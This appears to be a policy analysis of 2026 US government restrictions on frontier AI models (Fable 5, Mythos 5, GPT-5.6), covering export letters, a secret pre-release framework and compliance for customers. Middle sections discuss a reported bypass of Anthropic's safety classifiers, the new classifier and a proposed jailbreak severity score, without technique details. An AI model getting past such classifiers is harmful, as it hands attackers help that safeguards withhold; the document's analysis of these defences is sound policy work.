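Lutnick called the organizations "certain trusted partners" but did not explain, in the published parts of his letter, what made them trusted. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Nordqvist (2026) adds in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* that many were Fortune 500 companies and that the administration had not publicly detailed how it was selecting them.

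Anthropic most likely proposed names and the government approved or removed them, since that is how the two had handled the list of 111 organizations for Mythos Preview. Anthropic already had security information about its partners, and Commerce would have struggled to compile such a list by itself in two weeks. The two lists are similar in length but can't be the same, because many of the 111 organizations were foreign.

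Nationality was clearly one criterion. Work on critical infrastructure was evidently another, but it cannot have been enough, because there are far more than 100 American power companies, hospitals and banks. Somebody chose among them, and an organization that was left out had no published test to meet and no announced way to apply. The choice also mattered commercially, because a security company on the list could use Mythos 5 to find flaws for its customers while a competitor had to wait for access.

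### The new classifier

On June 26 it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" and a commitment to work with officials on protocols, standards and releases. Four days later Anthropic described a technical fix, a new version of the classifiers that monitor Fable 5's conversations.

These classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that a defender or an attacker might make. Anthropic also sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user whose bypass reaches only this margin has defeated the classifier but gained little of use in an attack. Anthropic had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says Amazon's finding falls within that margin.

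Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it expects the model's answers to lack the detail an attacker would need. The figure covers only this one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others. The added protection also causes more false alarms for programmers during routine coding and debugging.

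Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings in Anthropic's tests. A persistent user might get much the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards prevent this. If Anthropic is right that the bypass was harmless, the fix made users' work more annoying for very little gain in security. The fix makes much more sense if officials were right to fear that the same technique could get something worse from Fable 5.

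Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane repeats this as a finding by CAISI, but so far only Anthropic has described CAISI's opinion, and CAISI's results are not public. Anthropic's sentence could mean that CAISI thought well even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. If Anthropic has relayed this view accurately, it is awkward for Commerce, because Kessler credited CAISI with assessing such risks (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI could, however, consistently hold that the safeguards were very strong and that a model this capable needed stronger ones.

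### June 30: the controls withdrawn

Lutnick's letter of June 30 ended the license requirement for both models and all recipients. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services worldwide the next day. Most subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly usage allowance until July 7, after which they had to buy credits to keep using it.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, which saw the withdrawal letter, that Commerce reserved the right to reconsider and reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the specific terms of the commitments are undisclosed.

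The letter contains three commitments in general language. Anthropic published four commitments in more detail the same day. The table shows both sets, along with two other measures that people might mistake for conditions.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter, as reported | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and address them proactively | Investigate significant bypasses quickly and share new safeguards for testing |
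| Releases | Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models | Give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards before broad release |
| Malicious activity | Inform the government | Notify officials of significant misuse and share threat reports before publication |
| Resources | No commitment reported | Provide dedicated staff and computing power for government testing and joint research |
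| Other developers | No commitment reported | Work toward a shared, voluntary standard for the industry |
| New classifier | No specific requirement reported | In use on Fable 5 |
| Limits on Mythos 5 | License requirement withdrawn | Access still limited to approved US organizations |

The commitments in the middle column are the closest to formal conditions, because Lutnick tied them to a consequence. They are not license conditions, since there was no license to attach them to after June 30. Nothing in the reported text makes breaking a commitment an offense in itself, but a breach would give Commerce a reason to impose a new license requirement, and violating that requirement would be an offense.

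Anthropic's own promises appear voluntary. Nobody has reported that Lutnick required the computing power, for example, or the dedicated research teams. But the letter's wording is broad enough to cover several of the promises. If Anthropic stopped giving officials early access to new models, Commerce could easily describe that as a failure to work with the government on releases. If Anthropic loosened the classifier to reduce false alarms and somebody then revived Amazon's technique, officials could say the company had stopped addressing a known risk. A cautious company would therefore treat nearly all of these promises as binding.

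### A severity score for bypasses

Anthropic and the government had argued for more than two weeks about how serious one bypass was, without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic therefore proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) score, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It outlined the idea on June 30 and published a fuller draft in July. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

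Whoever assesses a bypass scores it on four scales:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

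The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise it, for instance if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain score is zero, the assessment stops and the bypass gets CJS-0, no matter how broad or well known it is.

Going by Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's bypass would probably not have got past the first step of the draft's score, because weaker public models could do everything in the report. The draft therefore assumes Anthropic's position in the June dispute. An official who thinks a model's capabilities make it dangerous, regardless of what rivals offer, would reject the score because of that step.

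There is good reason to measure a bypass against existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but every security scanner now detects it, so the same bypass would score zero today. However, the baseline rises whenever any developer releases a stronger model. A bypass that was dangerous in June could be rated informational by December because a competitor had carelessly released a stronger model, even though attackers would be better equipped.

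The draft also does not set a score at which a government should order a model offline, which is the hardest decision, and it does not assign an outside body to check a developer's scoring. Anthropic does promise to start preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming a bypass in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. The draft would have given Lutnick and Amodei common terms on June 12, but they would probably still have disagreed about capability gain.

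### Access to Mythos 5 after the controls

By July 1 Anthropic could legally have offered Mythos 5 to its foreign partners again, but it restored the model only to the US organizations approved on June 26. It said it was coordinating with the government to reach the other domestic and international members of Project Glasswing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a return to the situation before the order. That is roughly true of Fable 5 but not of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered to existing Mythos Preview users on June 9 regardless of country.

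Anthropic never meant to give Mythos 5 to everyone, so it would have limited access even without the government. The exclusion of partners it had already vetted is harder to attribute to the company alone, and Lutnick's warning is the most likely explanation. Anthropic had just promised to work with officials on releases and knew they could restore the controls by letter, so it had strong reason to wait for their agreement before sending the model abroad.

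Access widened first through products that use Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access to it. On August 21, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Claude Security, the company's code-scanning tool, now ran on the model. A customer submits code it owns and gets back a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* explains that Anthropic considers direct, unrestricted access the riskiest arrangement and thinks the danger drops sharply when users receive only a defined output, such as a patch. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same principle. Direct access through Glasswing was still expanding "alongside US government partners", with a focus on critical infrastructure.

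The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 in September. In October Anthropic let security teams apply for the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, through the expanded Cyber Verification Program. By November it had released Mythos 5.2, which security teams and life scientists can apply to use through separate verification programs. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the users as vetted organizations and mentions neither a nationality requirement nor a government list.

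Five months after Annex A, organizations can apply for access to a Mythos model, but Anthropic has not made clear how much officials still influence its decisions on applicants, particularly foreign ones.

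## Limited previews at the government's request

The Commerce Department issued an order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after Anthropic declined to withdraw them. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to restrict a comparable model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave about 20 companies access and held back general release for 13 days, though no known law required this. At the time, officials were still building the regular process for such cases that President Trump had called for on June 2.

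### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government and private networks against hackers. Section 3 covers the release of frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework.

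The test measures how good a model is at hacking and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the President's cybersecurity adviser), the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order gives Commerce no part in that decision. Hacking ability is the only criterion, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

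Under the framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The order's 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe it as a period before public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The government therefore gets access first, then chosen partners, then the public, and the order does not limit how long the partners' stage may last. A developer could give officials the full 30 days, run a six-week preview, release the model publicly after about ten weeks and still comply with the order. The 30 days are still a concession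 to industry, since an earlier draft had proposed up to 90 days before public release, according to The Information.

The order does not explain how to choose trusted partners or whose choice prevails if the developer and officials disagree. It gives only the purpose, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. The first lists of partners were rather different, with Fortune 500 companies prominent on the Mythos 5 list.

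Under the final clause of section 3, which officials have cited ever since, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes and does not stop an agency from using another law, though a White House official later described it to Axios as a bar on such requirements. Section 5 also preserves agencies' existing powers. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic ten days later relied on export control law, so it didn't breach the order, though it fitted poorly with the order's spirit.

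Trump gave up little by including the clause. As Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and the order invokes none. Developers gain little from the clause either, because section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue under the order.

### How OpenAI came to hold back GPT-5.6

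OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials around late May, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. On June 24 Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request to limit the launch came from the offices of the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

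In a June 25 memo reported by The Information, Altman told staff about the limited preview and wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

OpenAI's June 26 announcement of the preview describes notifying the government, whereas Altman's memo describes getting its approval. The announcement says OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and at their request was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI told Fortune that the procedure involved sharing names and receiving feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Because officials had asked for the restriction, their feedback probably works as a veto, though nobody has reported that they rejected a name.

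It is also unclear how open the launch would otherwise have been. Altman wrote on X that the preview was happening "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". But in its announcement, OpenAI also described a phased release as its own precaution, because tests cannot capture every way to misuse a model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit the number to around 20. Most likely OpenAI would have taken some precautions anyway, and the government made the first stage much smaller.

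The evidence about the danger was mixed. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. On one test of writing exploits, Sol, the strongest, roughly matched Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

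The preview also held back the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. The best argument for restricting them is that all three models had improved at hacking when given more time to reason. But OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, so keeping Terra from the public for two weeks can't have denied attackers much.

During the preview, partners used the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, but not through ChatGPT. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios, which reported it on July 8, that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead. By then OpenAI was expanding the preview globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. OpenAI made the models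 generally available on July 9.

A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, without naming any.

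Without those details, it is impossible to judge whether the two weeks made GPT-5.6 safer. CAISI's test results might have helped, but officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by Gizmodo.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI cases compared

The table compares the restrictions on Anthropic's two models in June with the GPT-5.6 preview.

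| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A license requirement under export control law, with penalties for violations | A request, with no reported legal duty to comply |
| Who picks users | Lutnick exempted a list for Mythos 5, probably from names Anthropic proposed | OpenAI proposed names and officials responded |
| Foreign persons | License required, except for staff of approved organizations and of Anthropic | No nationality rule reported; the preview expanded globally just before general release |
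| How it ends | Commerce withdraws the requirement and may reimpose it | OpenAI releases the model, in practice after officials signal they are satisfied |
| What can be appealed | Neither letter offered an appeal; a customer has sued | No formal decision to appeal, and the executive order creates no enforceable rights |

A government request worked much better than export rules for restricting a hosted model. It avoided the question of whether using the model counts as an export, and OpenAI did not have to identify which users were foreign nationals. A request could also restrict access for Americans at home, which the export rules could not do directly. For example, a hospital in Ohio got access to GPT-5.6 based on whether it was among the first 20 or so partners, regardless of its employees' citizenship.

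The request also left much less to challenge. Once Bloomberg had printed Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's customers could read it and argue about the two provisions he cited. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 on June 27 had no published decision to point to. If it complained to OpenAI, OpenAI could blame the government, and the government could answer that OpenAI was free to sell to whomever it liked.

OpenAI accepted these terms as a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It wanted a repeatable process. On the day of the general release, Altman said that government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick". The framework meant to provide this came three weeks later.

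### The unpublished framework

The order's 60-day deadline passed on August 1. On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework had been ready on time but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials briefed a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Forlini. Axios reported in September that officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, so even participating companies have had to rely largely on memory.

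Public knowledge of the framework therefore comes mostly from people who attended those briefings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The classified test may define them more precisely for the few developers allowed to know the threshold. But the definition was still unsettled in September, when one source described it as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

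During the review, the framework limits employees' access to the model, requires storage in a high-security environment and calls for detailed logs of who opens it. These precautions are sensible because anyone who stole the weights could use the model without the limits that staged access is meant to impose. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This lets the government test the safeguards along with the model, but leaves the developer little time to fix a problem before the planned launch.

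Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, which makes it harder for one of them to hold up a release because of a grudge. It also means that a developer may need several agreements before it can be confident of launching. This seemed to be the case in June, when Lutnick insisted on hearing from every relevant part of the government.

The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap, because nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, though, and a voluntary American process was unlikely to attract their makers. Hoefer, the lobbyist who wrote about the June order as a precedent, told Axios that the framework is a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and that a separate negotiation would deal with restrictions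 on Chinese models (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials told companies at the briefing that they might extend the framework to open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

The White House has still not published the text of its framework for testing AI models, which CBS News reported was unreleased as of September 10 in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) listed some of the questions outsiders could not answer in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A British or European agency that wants to test a model before release therefore cannot know whether Washington would object.

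Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1 to get the framework and related records, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

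The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes one of them, a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Seven pages leaves little room for rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the choice of partners, which may explain why companies had so many questions.

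The government's reasons for secrecy have also shifted. In August a White House official defended keeping the framework private, saying that officials did not have to broadcast material "just because things are unclassified". By October the government was withholding the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. The government may have classified it in the meantime, or the August official may have been imprecise.

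Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework. The government identified only one, a May draft of the executive order that includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and withheld that too. Officials hardly need a statute to test a model that a company offers them, though they would need one to punish a company for refusing. Allen's argument that the process has no legal authority of any kind is therefore too strong for a voluntary program.

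The other 28 records are messages sent to AI developers between June 25 and September 17. According to Bot Mutiny, they name trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model, drawn from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. The first message was sent the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began. These records are hard to reconcile with the White House statement that no permission is required or granted. The official may have meant only that OpenAI needed no permission for a general release, but in that case officials were still clearing the customers who got access before it.

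### Who set the limits on later models

Developers have continued to release their strongest models in stages since July. In most cases the developer has announced the limits as its own decision, and it is hard to tell how much officials influenced that decision.

Forlini reports that Google made a security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, available to the government ahead of its release in July. Early government access does not necessarily restrict anyone else's access, because a developer can let officials test a model for a month and then start selling it to all customers on the same day.

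OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3 and was the first the company rated "critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing after seeing that the model might reach that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It first gave Astra to organizations in Daybreak, its own cybersecurity program, and promised paying ChatGPT customers and software developers access within days. It planned to reserve the most powerful hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI offered Daybreak members $1 billion in credits, partly to help government agencies and utilities.

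On this account, OpenAI set the limits, following its own risk rating. The EU's cybersecurity agency also got access to Astra within about a week, so officials do not seem to have insisted on restricting it to American users. But in mid-September, two weeks after Astra's debut, the government was still sending developers lists of cleared partners. The public description of those messages does not name the models, and some of the messages could well concern Astra.

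OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, yet planned to expand access from the first customers to ordinary subscribers within days. That step had taken nearly two weeks for GPT-5.6. The extra testing before launch may have made the faster release possible. Officials may also have become used to models of this kind, or the process may have become smoother, as Altman had predicted in July.

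Anthropic now lets organizations apply for Mythos 5.2 through its own verification programs. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Anthropic chose this pause and can end it, without a letter from Lutnick, when it decides that its filters are good enough. For customers, the pause resembles the June shutdown, because in both cases the public can't get a model that exists or soon will. But the pause covers only general release, so Anthropic can still offer a new model to selected organizations. The pause isn't evidence of government licensing, although Anthropic has an extra reason to be careful with its next model after losing two to an order in June.

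### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, makes the fullest case that these steps amount to licensing in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that officials now influence what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He also argues that the order against Anthropic is an implied threat to any company that refuses. Conner concedes that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects to a president having this power without published rules or review. Officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's product while a favored competitor launched.

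People with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Fortune that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" to Semafor. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that secret rules violate the rule of law. They agree less about the remedy. Conner wants Congress to regulate frontier models and perhaps give the president limited power to restrict them, while Thierer worries that this system will be more burdensome than anything Biden proposed.

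The administration is right that the process is legally voluntary. Under a licensing system, acting without permission is an offense, but OpenAI would have committed no known offense by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The administration can also point out that OpenAI was working with officials before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot be the only reason it cooperated. A company about to sell a powerful hacking tool has its own good reasons to want the NSA's opinion first.

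However, OpenAI agreed to much more than testing. Two weeks after Commerce had shut down OpenAI's closest competitor, the company let officials clear its customers, though it openly disliked the arrangement. Kessler, the head of BIS, made the connection himself in July when he reminded Congress that the bureau had tools to use on companies that did not follow the voluntary route. His reminder makes it difficult to call the government's request wholly voluntary.

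The claim that the process is fast has better support, at least from the one case with a clear beginning and end. The delay was thirteen days, which is short for a product of this importance and shorter than most license applicants would hope for. The process took about six weeks if counted from OpenAI's first previews to officials, but OpenAI was presumably still preparing the model for much of that time. But the speed depends on goodwill. If officials had wanted to delay GPT-5.6 until September, OpenAI would have had no deadline to enforce and no published standard to show that it had met.

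For the leading American developers of closed models, "licensing in practice" fairly describes how the GPT-5.6 preview worked, and the messages clearing partners suggest that the practice continued afterward. It describes other companies' situation much less well, because the framework does not cover open models and makers of less advanced models will probably never have to deal with it. Semafor reports a concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining, whereas a real licensing system would have told them whether they needed to apply.

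## What developers and customers must be able to do

On June 12 Anthropic did not try to separate permitted users from barred ones because it had no quick way to do so. A developer that wants to keep serving permitted users under a similar order has to identify every route to the model, determine which people using each route are permitted, and be able to prove later what it did. Its business customers have to do much of this work too, because they know things about their staff that the developer doesn't.

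Lakeside, a hypothetical American company, writes software for hospitals and got Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing. It has 200 staff in the United States, including 24 on work visas and 10 with green cards, and another 12 developers in Toronto. If the order validly covered hosted access, it barred the 24 visa holders and the 12 Toronto developers, or 36 of 212 people.

### Finding every route to the model

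Customers could reach Fable 5 in many ways besides Anthropic's own website. At launch, AWS (2026) described two on Amazon's cloud alone: Amazon Bedrock, which keeps the customer's data within AWS, and Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. For Bedrock, AWS's technical documentation lists two kinds of web address and three versions of the model's name, so a filter that looked for one exact name would have missed the other two.

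Software built on the model added more ways to reach it. GitHub (2026) offered Fable 5 through ten versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, from a phone app to plug-ins for several code editors. For business customers, the model stayed off until an administrator enabled it, so a company that had never enabled it had no use of it through Copilot to track down.

Many companies also use a gateway, a service that takes requests in one format and passes them to models from several suppliers. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* advertised access to Fable 5 through Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. If Lakeside had blocked only Anthropic's own API, requests could still have gone through the other three.

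Access to a controlled model is hardest to find when it runs through a company's own tools. A developer in Toronto might file a bug report that a program in Chicago automatically sends to Fable 5, which writes a reply. The developer has used the model without logging in to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to look for such indirect access in sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents. It also advises them to check aliases and fallback settings, because a tool that automatically adopts the newest model may start using a controlled one without anyone deciding it should.

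The law's requirements for Lakeside itself are less clear. Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, and such a letter does not normally bind a company that BIS has not informed. But the EAR prohibit causing or aiding a violation, so a customer that knowingly passed the model on to barred staff would have taken a real risk.

### Deciding who may continue

The letter allowed access only to users who were in the United States and were also US citizens, permanent residents or protected persons. Most checks that online companies already run address only the first condition or neither.

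| Check | What it proves | Main errors | Cost | Privacy burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network location | Roughly where the connection comes from; nothing about citizenship or permanent residence | Admits foreign persons in the United States; a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise the location | Low | Low, since providers already see internet addresses |
| Billing country | Where the payer has an account; nothing about the user's status | Admits a US customer's foreign staff anywhere; may reject Americans who pay with a foreign card | Low | Low |
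| Company attestation | That an employer has vouched for its users' status | Only as good as the employer's records; goes out of date as people join, leave or travel | Moderate, mostly for the customer | Moderate; the employer sees the documents and the developer need not |
| Identity documents | Citizenship or permanent residence, if the user shows the right document | Many documents prove neither; some permitted users lack the expected ones; people share logins | High | High |

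At Lakeside, a block on foreign internet addresses would stop the 12 developers in Toronto but let in all 24 visa holders. If the Toronto office connects through Lakeside's VPN in Chicago, the block would miss those 12 as well. More precise location data wouldn't help. A citizen and a visa holder at neighboring desks in Chicago connect from the same place, probably through the same internet address, but the letter treated them differently because of who they were. Checking the billing country would work just as badly, because Lakeside pays for everyone from one American account.

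Location still matters because the letter also covered exports to any destination. Checking passports alone would wrongly admit a US citizen who opened the model while visiting the Toronto office. The developer has to check both the person and their location, and repeat the location check at every login.

For a restricted model such as Mythos 5, company attestation looks like the best first check. Lakeside could give Anthropic a list of permitted staff's accounts, and Anthropic could enable only those and also block access by location. Anthropic would still bear some risk if Lakeside made a mistake, because civil penalties under the EAR do not generally depend on intent. But it would deal with a few hundred organizations that it had already vetted.

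Consumers of Fable 5 have no employer to vouch for them, so Anthropic would have needed their documents. It had recently introduced an age check, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports speculation that the company could use it to admit only people who proved their citizenship. An age check doesn't necessarily establish citizenship, because an ordinary driver's license shows a date of birth but usually not a nationality. A citizens-only rule would also have been stricter than the letter, which did not bar green-card holders or refugees in the United States. A system that accepted only American passports and green cards would turn away refugees who have neither, even though the law permits them access.

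Rumors spread in June that Anthropic had already built such a system and that both models had returned around June 18 with identity checks on the major clouds. Tech Jack Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) found no evidence for these rumors, and both models were still off on June 22.

### Checking staff without discriminating

To make an attestation, Lakeside has to ask its staff about their citizenship or immigration status, and American employers can violate anti-discrimination law if they do this badly. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) describes two federal laws that employers must reconcile with export controls. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers from discriminating by citizenship, immigration status or national origin when recruiting or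 hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans several kinds of discrimination, including by national origin, and also covers working conditions.

The US Department of Justice's guidance, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), lets employers consider citizenship or immigration status in hiring only where a "law, regulation, government contract, or executive order" requires it. Export rules control who receives an item and contain no hiring requirements. Lakeside could therefore deny a visa holder access to Mythos 5 until a license arrived, but it should not advertise a job as citizens-only just because it involves the model.

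The department also tells employers to keep export checks separate from Form I-9, which every new employee in the United States uses to prove permission to work. Workers may choose which documents to show for the I-9, and many choose ones that don't reveal their citizenship. Lakeside therefore can't rely on its I-9 files to determine citizenship, and it would risk breaking the law if it demanded different I-9 documents to find out. It should run a separate check, explain why to the people it asks, and store the copies apart from its I-9 files.

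Employers have made expensive mistakes by applying export controls too strictly. Reed Smith's *DOJ warns employers not to discriminate* (2023) reports that in April 2023 the Justice Department announced a $365,000 settlement with an employer that had discriminated while trying to comply with them. The National Law Review identifies the employer as General Motors, which had to stop requiring green-card holders to present foreign passports as a condition of employment. Green-card holders are not foreign persons under the export rules, so the company did not need authorization for them.

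The guidance and the June order are hard to follow together because of timing. The department advises employers to check only people whose jobs require them to work with export-controlled items. Before 5:21 p.m. on June 12, using Fable 5 did not put anyone at Lakeside in that group. Surveying all staff in May would therefore have gone beyond the guidance, but a company that waited for the order could not have sorted its staff that evening. A sensible compromise is to prepare the questionnaire, secure storage and access groups in advance, and to ask about status only once a control exists. Lakeside would still lose the model for a few days, but probably not for 18 days.

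### Cutting off access and restoring it

Anthropic needed more than four and a half hours to switch off Fable 5, even without sorting users. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern on June 12, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions", according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a log of the outage. The software developer Simon Willison was running a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute through Anthropic's API. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 and an error a minute later. If Spencer Fane is right that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, the shutdown took about three times that long.

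The shutdown also cut off access through resellers. GitHub suspended the model across all of Copilot the same day. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told its customers, who build websites and apps, that it had suspended the model for all users and did not know if or when the model would return. A notice in Netlify's *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) warned that requests to the model would fail until Anthropic restored access.

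A gateway is even less able than Anthropic to tell permitted users from barred ones. Vercel knows which company built an app but may know nothing about the people who use it. To serve only permitted users, Anthropic would have to require Vercel to get attestations from its customers, and each customer to get them from its own users. One careless company in the chain would let barred users in. A gateway that offers many models can drop one much more easily than it can screen users, and all three companies either kept Anthropic's other models available or didn't mention them in their notices.

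Access was restored in a less orderly way than it was shut off. Vercel restored access on July 1, the same day as Anthropic's own services (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). But in Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, a developer tried several regions and names on one of Bedrock's two kinds of address, and every attempt produced an error that the model did not exist. Customers should therefore test each of their routes before telling staff that a model is back.

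### Records and license applications

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* sets a five-year retention period for the records that the EAR require companies to keep. The period starts at the latest of several events, including the export and any later diversion the company knows of. If an agency asks for a record, the company needs that agency's written permission to destroy it, even after the five years end.

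Lakeside can't rely on Anthropic to hold the evidence. Anthropic deletes Fable 5 prompts and answers after 30 days, and they would not necessarily show which employee was using a shared account. Lakeside needs its own log of who could reach the model, when it cut each person off, and which replacement it used. Greenberg Traurig recommends keeping a record of the cutoff times and the replacement. The log should record whether each person was permitted or barred, and the passport copies should stay in the separate export file.

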